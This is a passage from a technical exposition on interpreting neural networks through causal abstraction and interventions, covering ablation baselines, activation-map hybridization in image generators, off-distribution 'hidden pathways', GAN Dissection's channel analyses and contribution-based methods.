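If the analyst may change the entries in any way, changing the mean has a definite effect only if all the entries have equal effects. If the analyst must shift all the entries by the same amount, changing the mean always has a definite effect, equal to the average of the individual effects, here (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. A convolution is linear before its nonlinear function is applied, so the mean is enough under every possible change only if the next step gives every position the same weight.

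A uniform shift still has a definite result for each image after the nonlinear function, but its effect can differ between images. For example, adding 1 to every entry of map A raises the output of max(0, top-left − 2) from 2 to 3, while the same shift to map B leaves the output at 0.

An analyst might instead define "set the mean to 1" as selecting generated images where the mean is already 1. This isn't an intervention, and *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows that it can make a correlation due to a shared cause look like a causal effect. For example, a channel's outgoing weights might all be zero while its mean is high whenever the latent inputs produce trees. Many of the images selected for a high mean would then show trees, although the channel has no influence on the images.

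A coarse model can make the same mistake while fitting ordinary data perfectly. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the drug works only for them. About 85% of patients who choose to take both doses recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A model that merges the doses into a single treatment variable can reproduce all the observed frequencies and still predict that 85% would recover if everyone had to take both. Likewise, matching a generator's normal outputs is no evidence that a coarse model predicts interventions correctly.

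Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, develop the option of assigning probabilities by treating a coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed interventions that fit its description. In their example, an insurance claim succeeds with a probability of 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another. At one company, 80% of the cheap plans are of the better kind, so choosing "a cheap plan" there gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At a second company, the proportions are reversed and the rate is 0.26.

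This makes the effect definite but complicates the model. The company now influences the claim even when the analyst has fixed the plan as "cheap", so the graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Similarly, if a generator takes a class label as input and the label affects which maps with a mean of 1 are common, the label needs its own arrow to the output, bypassing the channel's mean. Keeping the whole map as the value avoids the extra arrow.

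### Groups and overlapping variables

When variables are groups of channels, the analyst also has to decide which groups to connect with arrows. Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 paper uses cluster causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from one group to another if any member of the first directly influences any member of the second. In a standard convolutional layer, every channel feeds every channel of the next layer, so the diagram has an arrow from each group to every group in the next layer, but it doesn't show which of these connections are strong.

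Groups that span several layers can create cycles. An analyst might want such groups when, as Besserve and colleagues found in one face generator, noticeable effects require intervening on channels in two successive layers. Suppose a "hair" group and a "face" group each contain channels from both layers. If the earlier channels in each group influence the later channels in the other, each group becomes a cause of the other, even though the network has no loops. Xia and Bareinboim exclude such cases by requiring an order in which causes come before effects. The analyst can meet this requirement by keeping the two layers' channels in separate variables.

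Averaging activations within each group would also make the direction of causation ambiguous. Changing the earlier hair channels would make the hair average look like a cause of the face average, while changing the earlier face channels would suggest the reverse. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses four variables connected in this way to argue that the causal direction between averages can depend on which actions are available.

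Even within one layer, a summary can describe a variable's causes well and its effects badly. Englberger and Dhami distinguish grouping values by their shared effects from grouping them by how their causes influence them, and illustrate the second with 100 voters and two advertisements. If the advertisements affect a group of voters only through its total number of yes votes, that total captures everything the advertisements do to the group. But the total may predict poorly what happens after the vote, if it matters who voted yes. Similarly, if all the entries of a map always rise and fall together, the mean fully describes how the latent inputs change the map, but an analyst who sets the mean by changing one entry can still get a result that the mean wouldn't predict.

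Fields outside machine learning also use causal variables with many components. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, 2025) considers cases like climate science, where one variable covers a grid of locations and researchers often average over the grid before inferring from data which variables cause which. The paper proposes scores for how much averaging distorts that inference, and separates this question from whether the average is a valid causal abstraction. The distinction still applies in a neural network, although the connections are already known. A channel's mean may be good enough for ranking channels by activity but not for use as a variable in interventions.

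D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, try to learn the summary itself from data, without access to either causal model or to any interventions. They require that translating a coarse value into a detailed one and back returns the original value. The mean meets this requirement because 1 becomes a map filled with ones, whose mean is 1. But reducing map A to its mean and translating it back would also produce a map filled with ones, and the next neuron's output would drop from 2 to 0. The requirement therefore can't replace a test of effects, and D'Acunto and colleagues note that a summary meeting all their criteria isn't guaranteed to be the true one.

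Another problem is that directions that share neurons cannot always be set independently. Geiger and colleagues give an example where they can, in which two neurons store two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the axes back gives one variable for each value and loses no information. But three concepts represented as three directions in the space of two neurons, as in an example from Englberger and Dhami, cannot all be set independently.

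Geiger and colleagues use two properties of ordinary interventions to check whether something behaves like a separate variable. Interventions on different variables should give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable should completely replace the first. Overlapping variables can fail the first test. For example, an analyst might treat the first of two neurons and the sum of both as separate variables, and set the sum by changing both neurons by the same amount. If both neurons start at 0, setting the first neuron to 1 and then the sum to 5 gives (3, 2), while the reverse order gives (1, 2.5). Whole channels don't have this problem because no two of them share a neuron.

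### When the match is only approximate

An abstraction is not exact if even one permitted intervention gives different results in the network and the causal model. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out that reducing the number of dimensions breaks the invariance condition whenever the lost information matters downstream. A summary of a trained network's activations will usually lose some information of this kind, so it is more useful to measure how large the errors are.

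Geiger and colleagues measure how closely a coarse model approximates a detailed one by calculating the distance between the two models' results for each intervention, assigning each intervention a probability, and combining the distances into one number with a statistic such as the average. In their example, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, while the coarse model handles only multiples of 10, so its inputs are rounded down. For 12 + 15, the detailed result is 27, which rounds down to 20 and matches the coarse model's 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 + 15, the detailed result is 32, which rounds down to 30, but the coarse model still gives 20. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely. Other definitions of approximate abstraction use the largest error, which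 here is 10.

The probabilities of the maps can matter even more than the choice of statistic. Suppose a coarse model uses the channel's mean and predicts that the neuron computing max(0, top-left − 2) outputs 0 whenever the mean is 1. If 99% of the tested maps look like map B and 1% look like map A, the average error is only 0.02. If the two maps are equally common, the average error is 1. The largest error is 2 in both cases. An analyst who tests only typical maps could conclude that the mean is an excellent variable, even though the model gives a wrong prediction when an intervention keeps the mean at 1 but puts all the activation in the top-left corner.

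## Intervening on a single neuron and on a whole activation map

To intervene on a variable, an analyst has to choose a new value for it. A neuron needs one number. An activation map needs hundreds, and most of the combinations an analyst could write in never occur when the network runs normally. Mueller and colleagues measure an effect by comparing some property m of the output with and without the intervention:

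effect = m(V keeps its value v) − m(V is set to v′)

If a generated picture has 900 tree pixels normally and 300 after the intervention, the effect is 600. A different v′ could give a different effect for the same variable in the same picture.

### Choosing a value for a neuron

The simplest choice is zero. Mueller and colleagues object that zero has no special meaning for a neuron whose usual value is something else. Suppose V varies between 4 and 6 across images, with a mean of 5, and the next step computes

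- Y := max(0, V − 3)

In an image where V is 6, Y is 3. Setting V to zero lowers Y to 0, an effect of 3, while setting V to its mean lowers Y to 2, an effect of 1. Since Y normally stays between 1 and 3, zeroing V also gives the later layers a value they never otherwise receive.

Zeroing a neuron tests whether the network needs its output at all. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing the output with its mean deletes only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps whatever they have in common. A neuron that is 5 in every image would show no effect when replaced with its mean, even if zeroing it ruined every picture. The effect also depends on which reference inputs are used, since a mean over church images keeps what churches share, while a mean over all kinds of buildings may not.

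The mean can also be an unusual value. If a neuron is 0 in half of all images and 10 in the other half, its mean of 5 never occurs. Resample ablation avoids this by using the neuron's value from another input chosen at random, here 0 or 10. But the new value carries its own information. If 10 normally occurs in images with a tree, the later layers may generate one.

An intervention can delete information that the network needed, or it can insert information that is misleading to later layers or inconsistent with the other activations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing. Both effects change the output, but only the effect of deletion measures how much the network relied on the original value. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the replacement constant that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible to the originals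 on average. A random replacement chosen independently of the input can't do better, because its expected error is an average of the errors of different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those errors.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant had only 11% of the effect of zeroing, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of the mean. They attribute the rest of those effects to spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with an intervention that copies activations from a matching sentence with different names was 0.59 for zeroing, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. However, the best constant isn't necessarily a value that the component ever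 takes, because it is chosen only by its effect on the output.

Replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matching sentence is a narrower test than replacing it with any of these constants. Mueller and colleagues use the example of "The key" and "The keys", which differ only in grammatical number. Copying a neuron's value from one to the other shows whether the neuron matters for that difference, but misses neurons that matter for the task in other ways. Replacing the value with zero or the mean catches more neurons, including some irrelevant to the question. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "dog" could affect whether the model continues with "is" or "are" without having any general role in grammar.

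Zeroing remains common, although it can disrupt later components in language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the researchers zeroed the others instead of setting them to their means. However, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions in five language models whether they zeroed sets of components and neurons or set them to their means. Zeroing is easier to justify in a convolutional layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, because many of its neurons are often at zero anyway.

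### Sweeping a neuron through a range

Because a neuron has only one number, an analyst can try many values and plot the output against them. The result is a response curve. Suppose the brightness Y of a lamp depends on V like this:

- Y := min(max(0, V − 1), 3)

| V | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If V is 5 in the current image and 4 on average, setting V to its mean has no effect, while setting it to zero dims the lamp by 3. The curve shows that the lamp starts to brighten when V passes 1 and stops brightening at 4, which can't be seen from either test.

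Curves take more computation. Trying 20 values for each of the 131,072 neurons in the example layer takes about 2.6 million runs per image, or a little over seven hours at 100 runs per second. It makes more sense to sweep only neurons that a faster test has picked out. Each curve also describes just one image, since the other neurons in the layer keep their values from that image. The same neuron may have a different curve in another image.

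The analyst should record the neuron's normal range before sweeping it, because beyond that range the curve shows how later layers react to inputs they don't normally get. Besserve and colleagues warn that a very large value can saturate neurons in later layers, so that they hardly respond to anything else. Researchers sometimes use such values. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite experiments that multiplied a language model's activations by as much as 15.

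### Setting a whole map

A sweep is impossible for a map of 16×16 positions. Even with only ten values per entry, there are 10²⁵⁶ possible maps. Analysts therefore use a few standard changes, shown here for a 2×2 map:

```
original   zeroed   halved   5 at top left   copied
  0 2       0 0      0 1          5 2          3 3
  4 2       0 0      2 1          4 2          0 1
```

Zeroing the map removes everything the channel passes on, so it tests whether the picture needs this channel.

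Scaling an activation map keeps its pattern and changes only the strength. An analyst can multiply the map by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and plot the results as a response curve. This tests whether a stronger version of the same pattern makes, for example, a larger or denser tree. Scaling explores only one line through a 256-dimensional space, so it can't show what would happen if the pattern moved to the left.

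Forcing a constant at chosen positions tests whether activity there is enough to make something appear. Bau and colleagues do this in *GAN Dissection* with a separate constant for each channel and each kind of object. For doors, the constant is the channel's average activation at positions where the generated image has a door, weighted by how much of each position the door covers. If a channel's activation is 6 at a fully covered position and 3 at a half-covered one, the constant is (1 × 6 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 5. Their search for sets of channels uses a partial version of this change, with a strength α between 0 and 1:

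new value = α × constant + (1 − α) × old value

With a constant of 5, an old value of 1 and α = 0.25, the new value is 2. The result also depends on the surroundings, since the values that produced doors on buildings failed to produce them in the sky. The channels may therefore still produce doors elsewhere when an insertion fails at one position.

Copying the map from another input tests what the channel contributed for that input. Its advantage over the other changes is that the channel actually produced this combination of 256 numbers. A map of constants, a doubled map or even the average of many maps may be a pattern the channel never produces.

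### Counterfactual mappings and faithfulness

Besserve and colleagues define these interventions formally. Let g be the generator, which turns a latent vector z into an image y. The analyst chooses a set E of internal variables and a rule h that assigns them new values. The unit-level counterfactual, Yₕ(z), is the image that g would have produced from z if the variables in E had taken the values given by h.

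A counterfactual mapping starts from an image y instead, and applies the modified model to the latent vector recovered from it, g⁻¹(y):

y → Yₕ(g⁻¹(y))

The mapping is faithful if every image it returns is one that the unmodified generator could produce from some latent vector. That is, if 𝒴 is the set of images the generator can produce, then Yₕ(g⁻¹(y)) must be in 𝒴 for every y in 𝒴.

The small model from the first section can illustrate this. It computes V₁ := 2Z, V₂ := Z + 1 and Y := V₁ + V₂, so Y = 3Z + 1. If Z can be anything from 0 to 5, the possible outputs run from 1 to 16. Consider two interventions on V₁:

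| Intervention | Output for Z = 3 (normally 10) | Outputs for all Z | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ := 0 | 4 | 1 to 6 | yes |
| V₁ := 12 | 16 | 13 to 18 | no |

The first intervention is faithful even though no input makes V₁ equal 0 while V₂ equals 4. Faithfulness concerns the outputs, and the model also outputs 4 without intervention when Z = 1. The second is unfaithful because for Z = 5 it gives 18, which the model can't produce without intervention, although it can produce the output given for Z = 3.

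Faithfulness is harder to achieve when a model outputs an image than when it outputs a single number. A 64×64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and the small number of latent inputs limits the possible images just as it limits the possible maps. An arbitrary change inside the network is therefore unlikely to produce one of those images. Besserve and colleagues also note that the sets of values a generator can produce are usually hard to describe, so an analyst can't simply check whether an image belongs to one. They look for interventions that are likely to be faithful, and take the new values from the generator itself.

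### Hybridization step by step

Their procedure, hybridization, copies the maps of some channels from one generated image to another:

1. Choose a layer and a set of its channels.
2. Draw two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, independently at random.
3. Run the generator on z₂ and store the maps of the chosen channels.
4. Run the generator on z₁ up to the chosen layer. Keep the maps of all other channels and replace those of the chosen channels with the stored ones.
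5. Run the remaining layers to get the hybrid image.
6. Compare the hybrid with the image that z₁ produces normally.

The pixels that differ between the hybrid and the first image show where the chosen channels matter. Comparing the hybrid with the second image as well can show what those channels contribute. If the hybrid has the first person's face and the second person's hair, the chosen channels probably carry information about hair.

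If the hybrid from a single pair of latent vectors looks just like the first image, the channels may have no influence, or their maps may happen to be similar for both vectors. Besserve and colleagues therefore average the absolute pixel differences over many pairs to get an influence map. Without absolute values, if one pair brightened a pixel by 20 and another darkened it by 20, the changes would cancel.

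Hybridization resembles resample ablation, since both take new values from a random input. Resample ablation is mostly used to measure what the network loses, whereas a hybrid image also shows what the new values add. In BigGAN, the later blocks also receive the latent inputs and class label directly, and in a hybrid these still come from the first image. The hybrid can therefore resemble the first image for reasons unrelated to the layer under study.

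### Neighbouring neurons and related channels

Copying a whole map helps because neurons in the same map often depend on each other. Suppose P and Q are neighbouring neurons in one channel. Each ranges from 0 to 6, but they never differ by more than 0.1. A third neuron, R, is at the same position as P in another channel and also stays within 0.1 of P. One filter in the next layer detects edges by computing P − Q, and another computes P − R.

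| State | P | Q | R | P − Q | P − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P alone set to 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| First channel's map copied | 5 | 4.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Both channels' maps copied | 5 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A value of 5 is well within P's normal range. But with Q still at 1, the edge detector receives a difference of 4, which is 40 times the largest difference that occurs naturally. The generator might draw a hard outline in the middle of a smooth wall, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that P controls outlines. Copying the whole map also gives Q a matching value, which keeps the difference at 0.05.

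If the analyst copies only one channel, the second filter still receives a difference of 4, because R belongs to the channel that was not copied. Both differences stay small only if the analyst copies both channels together.

Grant and colleagues give a similar example in which the broken relationship leads to a false conclusion. A network classifies inputs by the sign of

- Y := H₁ − H₂ + (H₃ + H₄) / 2

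H₁ and H₂ are equal for every natural input, so they always cancel and never influence the classification. One input produces the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and Y = 1, and another produces (3, 3, −1, −1) and Y = −1. Copying H₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes Y to −1, the class of the second input. The same change would occur if H₂ normally carried the class information. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks, but partial cancellation could mislead an analyst in the same way.

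They also prove that copying single neurons always produces a natural state, for all pairs of inputs and all choices of neurons, exactly when every value one neuron can take can occur together with every combination of values of the others. If the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, for example, taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. A convex set of natural states, meaning one without dents or holes, meets the condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

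The same reasoning applies to channels. Besserve and colleagues call a set of channels a module if its values combine freely with those of all the other channels. Hybridizing a module therefore never puts the layer in an unnatural state. They prove that a set is a module when it and the remaining channels depend on separate latent inputs. In an ordinary generator, every latent input can influence every channel, so the architecture does not guarantee this separation.

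### How far common interventions move a network from its natural states

Grant and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing language models' natural activations with their activations after three common interventions. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations. The second replaces the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations and copies some of the rotated coordinates from another input. The first experiment used 100 contexts and the second used 2,000 vectors, both with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third used 1,000 vectors from another Llama-based model.

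Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance each point in one cloud has to move to turn it into another cloud. For all three interventions, the distance between the intervened and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because leaving the natural states can be harmless.

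An intervention that produces an unnatural combination of activations is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, A + B, then replacing (1, 1) with (3, −1) changes nothing downstream, even if the second pair never occurs naturally. But the replacement would still mislead someone who wanted to know how much A and B each contribute to that sum. Whether a change is harmless therefore depends on the claim the analyst wants to support.

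Grant and colleagues call other cases "pernicious", and construct a small network to show how they arise. It has four activations, X₁ to X₄, and three hidden neurons:

- H₁ := max(0, 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂ + 0.5X₄ − 0.5)
- H₂ := max(0, X₂ − 0.5)
- H₃ := max(0, X₁ + X₂ − X₃ − X₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the hidden neurons' activations is positive. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B states.

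| State | X₁ to X₄ | H₁, H₂, H₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, after intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

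The intervention turns both class B states into class A, but this does not show that it has found what distinguishes the classes. In the first case, the result comes entirely from H₃, which is zero for every natural state, so the network never uses this neuron to recognize class A. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural class A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three hidden neurons are zero and the effect disappears.

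A hidden pathway can also have effects that don't show up in the first test. In an extended version of the network, a third class, C, depends on H₃ and a separate context value. Natural states never lead to class C while the context value is below 1. After the intervention, H₃ is active, and a context value of 0.9 is enough to produce class C. An analyst who tests the intervention only with low context values would see the expected class A and miss this change. Similarly, an altered map in a generator might look harmless in a hundred church pictures but cause an artifact in another.

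As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training distributed alignment search. For each intervention, they collect natural activations that have the values the intervention is supposed to produce, and average them. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered activations and this average. In the experiment with the Llama-based model, small penalties reduced the earth mover's distance without making the interventions less accurate.

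In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone, instead of on the network's behaviour, reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% with either method. The penalty also improved results when the rotation was learned on some classes and tested on others. In these tests, larger distances during training were associated with lower accuracy on the new classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

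The penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. A state close to an average also isn't necessarily natural. In the table above, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't assign to class A. The method also requires an intervention with trainable parts. Hybridization with a fixed set of channels has none, so an analyst can't apply the penalty to it directly.

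Some of Grant and colleagues' other suggestions carry over more easily. An analyst can report how far the altered activations are from natural ones, repeat the intervention in varied contexts, and check whether it activates neurons that are normally inactive. They also propose finding the natural states closest to an altered one, fitting a flat surface through them, and projecting the altered state onto it. If the part the projection removes doesn't affect the output, it is probably harmless, although this check can miss effects that appear only in other contexts.

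### Leaving the natural range on purpose

Sometimes the analyst wants activations that the network wouldn't produce naturally. Someone who plans to delete a channel from a generator should test the deletion by setting the channel's map to zero, even if the channel never outputs an all-zero map by itself, because the later layers will receive zeros after the deletion. Likewise, to check that a direction in activation space has no effect on later layers, the analyst has to move the activations along it, possibly further than they ever go naturally.

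Besserve and colleagues are also interested in unfaithful counterfactuals because, while some are broken pictures, others show objects in surroundings where the generator never places them. They compare creating such scenes to people's ability to imagine an elephant in a china shop. They mixed channels across BigGAN's classes to make pictures such as a teddy bear in a tree, and used them to test whether image classifiers still recognize an object in an unusual setting.

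A faithful intervention would be too restrictive for this purpose, since it could return only pictures that the generator can already make. The analyst needs to judge the results by whether they are coherent and useful. A convincing teddy bear in a tree is evidence that the later layers can draw this object and this background together, but not that the two vary independently when the generator runs normally. A broken picture doesn't prove that the chosen channels have no separate role, because that pair of maps may have been incompatible.

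## Measuring what individual channels and small sets of them do

An analyst who wants to know what makes trees appear in generated pictures of churches can rank channels by how much they affect the trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues did this for Progressive GANs that generate churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. They first looked, without intervening, for channels whose activation maps line up with an object in the image. They then switched sets of channels on and off to find which ones produce the object.

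### Matching channels to objects

Generated images come without labels, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class. Theirs distinguishes 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Comparing a channel with a class takes four steps:

1. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image.
2. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold.
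3. Count the pixels that are both marked and in the class (the intersection), and the pixels that are at least one of the two (the union).
4. Average both counts over many images and divide the first average by the second.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. If the marked area has 40 pixels, the trees have 50 and the two share 30, the union is 60 and the IoU is 0.5. If a second image has no overlap and a union of 40, the IoU for both images together is 30/100 = 0.3. Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of channel and class, using separate images to find the level at which knowing whether a pixel is marked gives the most information about whether it belongs to the class.

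Typical scores are far below 1. One channel in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with 0.29. A map of 8×8 entries is too coarse to trace an outline exactly, so even a channel that responds only to tables would score below 1 because of errors at the edges. The tables that the first channel matches differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the channel is unlikely to follow a single texture. In its layer, 31 of the 512 channels match tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas.

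The kind of concept a channel matches also depends on its layer. In the living-room generator, almost no channels in the first convolutional layer match objects. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 do, while those from layer 10 onward mostly match materials, edges and colours. Someone looking for a "sofa" variable should therefore start in the middle layers.

A segmentation network can recognize only the classes it has, so Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe what channels respond to. For each of the 512 channels in layer4 of a living-room generator, five to nine people saw the images that activated the channel most and described the highlighted areas in one or two words. For 201 channels, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave 154 of these channels a confident label, and for 149 of those, most raters accepted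 the label. One channel that the method couldn't label responds to the white stripes above and below a letterboxed picture.

The five rejected labels show a risk of judging a channel by its strongest activations. In the top 20 images for one channel, the highlighted areas were mostly sofas, but across 1,000 images the channel was active on ceilings more often than on sofas.

People did not agree on a name for the other 311 channels. Some may be polysemantic, and others may respond to patterns that different people describe in different words. They can still affect the image, so an analyst can't leave them out of a causal model just because they have no agreed name.

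### The average causal effect and the search for a set

A channel can match trees without producing them. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues ablate a set of channels by setting it to zero, and insert it by setting each channel to its constant for the class, described in the previous section. The average causal effect of the set is

average causal effect = (average amount of the class after insertion) − (average amount after ablation)

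The averages run over images and positions. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested positions, 60% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Bau and colleagues divide the effect by the normal amount to compare rare classes with common ones, which gives 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75.

Two sets with different roles can have the same average causal effect. If insertion raises the share of trees from 20% to 35% and ablation changes nothing, the difference between the two averages is 0.15. It is also 0.15 if insertion changes nothing and ablation lowers the share from 20% to 5%. In the first case, the set can add trees, but the generator also makes trees without it. In the second, the set is necessary for most trees but can't add any. Looking at the two averages separately distinguishes these cases.

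To choose a set, Bau and colleagues use the continuous relaxation from the section on costs, with a strength α for each of the 512 channels. The optimizer minimizes

loss = −(average causal effect of the partial intervention) + λ × (length of the vector α)

The second term is the penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the effect. The search starts from each channel's IoU score divided by the highest score. For example, if the highest score were 0.20, a channel scoring 0.10 would start at 0.5.

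For a rare object like a door, most positions are useless for the search because no intervention would produce a door there, for example in the sky. The optimizer therefore works on a selected sample in which half of the positions contain a door that ablation could remove, and the other half have no door but would get one if all 512 channels were set to their door constants.

The penalty doesn't fix the size of the set, so Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Using the same number each time allows a fair comparison between objects and between generators, but 20 is a convention, not an estimate of how many channels an object depends on.

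### What twenty channels can remove or add

In a network that generates images of conference rooms, ablating 20 channels chosen for people removed most of the people, and ablating sets chosen for curtains and windows removed those objects about as well. Ablating sets chosen for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them entirely. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar object, such as a painting, replaced a window.

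Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned it as a required part of the scene. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Alternatively, more than 20 channels may produce the chairs. Where 65 channels match sofas, for example, ablating 20 channels leaves at least 45 of the 65 working. Ablating progressively larger sets would help distinguish these explanations. Bau and colleagues did this for trees in the church generator, and the trees dwindled as the set grew, while the buildings stayed.

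When several channels produce an object such as a tree, the whole set is a better candidate for "the tree variable" than any single channel, and the analyst switches its members together.

The effect of even a well-chosen set of channels depends on where in the image it is applied. Bau and colleagues set the same 20 door channels to the same values at one position at a time in the church generator. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, orientation, material and style fitted that building. It worked especially well where there was already a window, and it could enlarge an existing door. No door appeared in trees or sky.

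To see where the effect is lost, they measured how much each later layer changed, relative to its usual activations. The change grew from layer4 to a peak at layer12, and in the last layers it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers thus combine the inserted values with the activations around them. A causal model that computes "door" from the door channels alone is therefore wrong, because "door" also depends on the other channels at that position and nearby.

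Averaging over positions hides this dependence. If insertion always produces a door at 5 of 64 positions and never at the others, the average effect is 5/64, or about 0.08. An analyst who saw only this number might conclude that the channels have a weak effect at every position.

### Removing artifacts

The same kind of intervention can repair a generator. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 channels, and in about ten minutes identified 20 channels associated with visible defects. They then ablated these channels and evaluated the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones.

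FID passes both collections through an image classifier called Inception and compares the activations in one of its late layers. It uses their means, their spreads and the correlations between them. With a single activation, the formula would be

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

If the activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for real images, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 for generated ones, the FID is (5 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. A lower FID is better, and two collections with the same statistics have an FID of 0. FID compares collections, so it can't measure the quality of a single image.

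| Images | FID |
|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 |
| After ablating the 20 artifact channels | 27.14 |
| After ablating 20 random channels | 43.17 |

People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images with random channels ablated. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the work, gives different FID values (52.87, 32.11 and 52.27), but the pattern is the same.

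Given the random control, it is very unlikely that ablating just any 20 channels improves the pictures. However, this test used 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the artifact channels. The 16-point drop therefore applies to the generator's worst cases, and its average output probably improves less.

FID can also partly replace the human search. Bau and colleagues computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated each channel most. Ten of the 20 channels with the worst scores were also among the 20 that people had picked.

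### Small sets of channels in classifiers

In more recent tests on image classifiers, small, well-chosen sets of channels also had large effects on one target. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small network with 224 filters that sorts photographs into ten classes. For each class, they chose eight filters that responded more selectively to that class than to any other, and zeroed them on images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%, compared with a drop of 3.6 points for eight random filters.

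The gap between chosen and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, so the network's recognition of a class doesn't depend on just one or two filters. For deer, the gap with eight filters was only 4.7 points, so a set of filters that is selective for a class isn't guaranteed to be necessary for recognizing it.

Chouman and colleagues also multiplied the selected filters' activations by 30, 50 or 70 to make the network classify images of one class as another. This worked in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Values that large are far outside the normal range, so the zeroing test is better evidence of how the network uses these filters on ordinary images.

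### CODEC: measuring contributions instead of activations

Selecting filters by their activity can fail because an active channel may have no influence on the output, or may lower the score for the class it responds to. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore start from each neuron's contribution to the output. Their method, CODEC, uses a technique called integrated gradients. It moves gradually from a baseline image to the actual one and adds up, for each neuron,

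contribution = sum over steps of (slope of the output with respect to the neuron) × (change in the neuron during the step)

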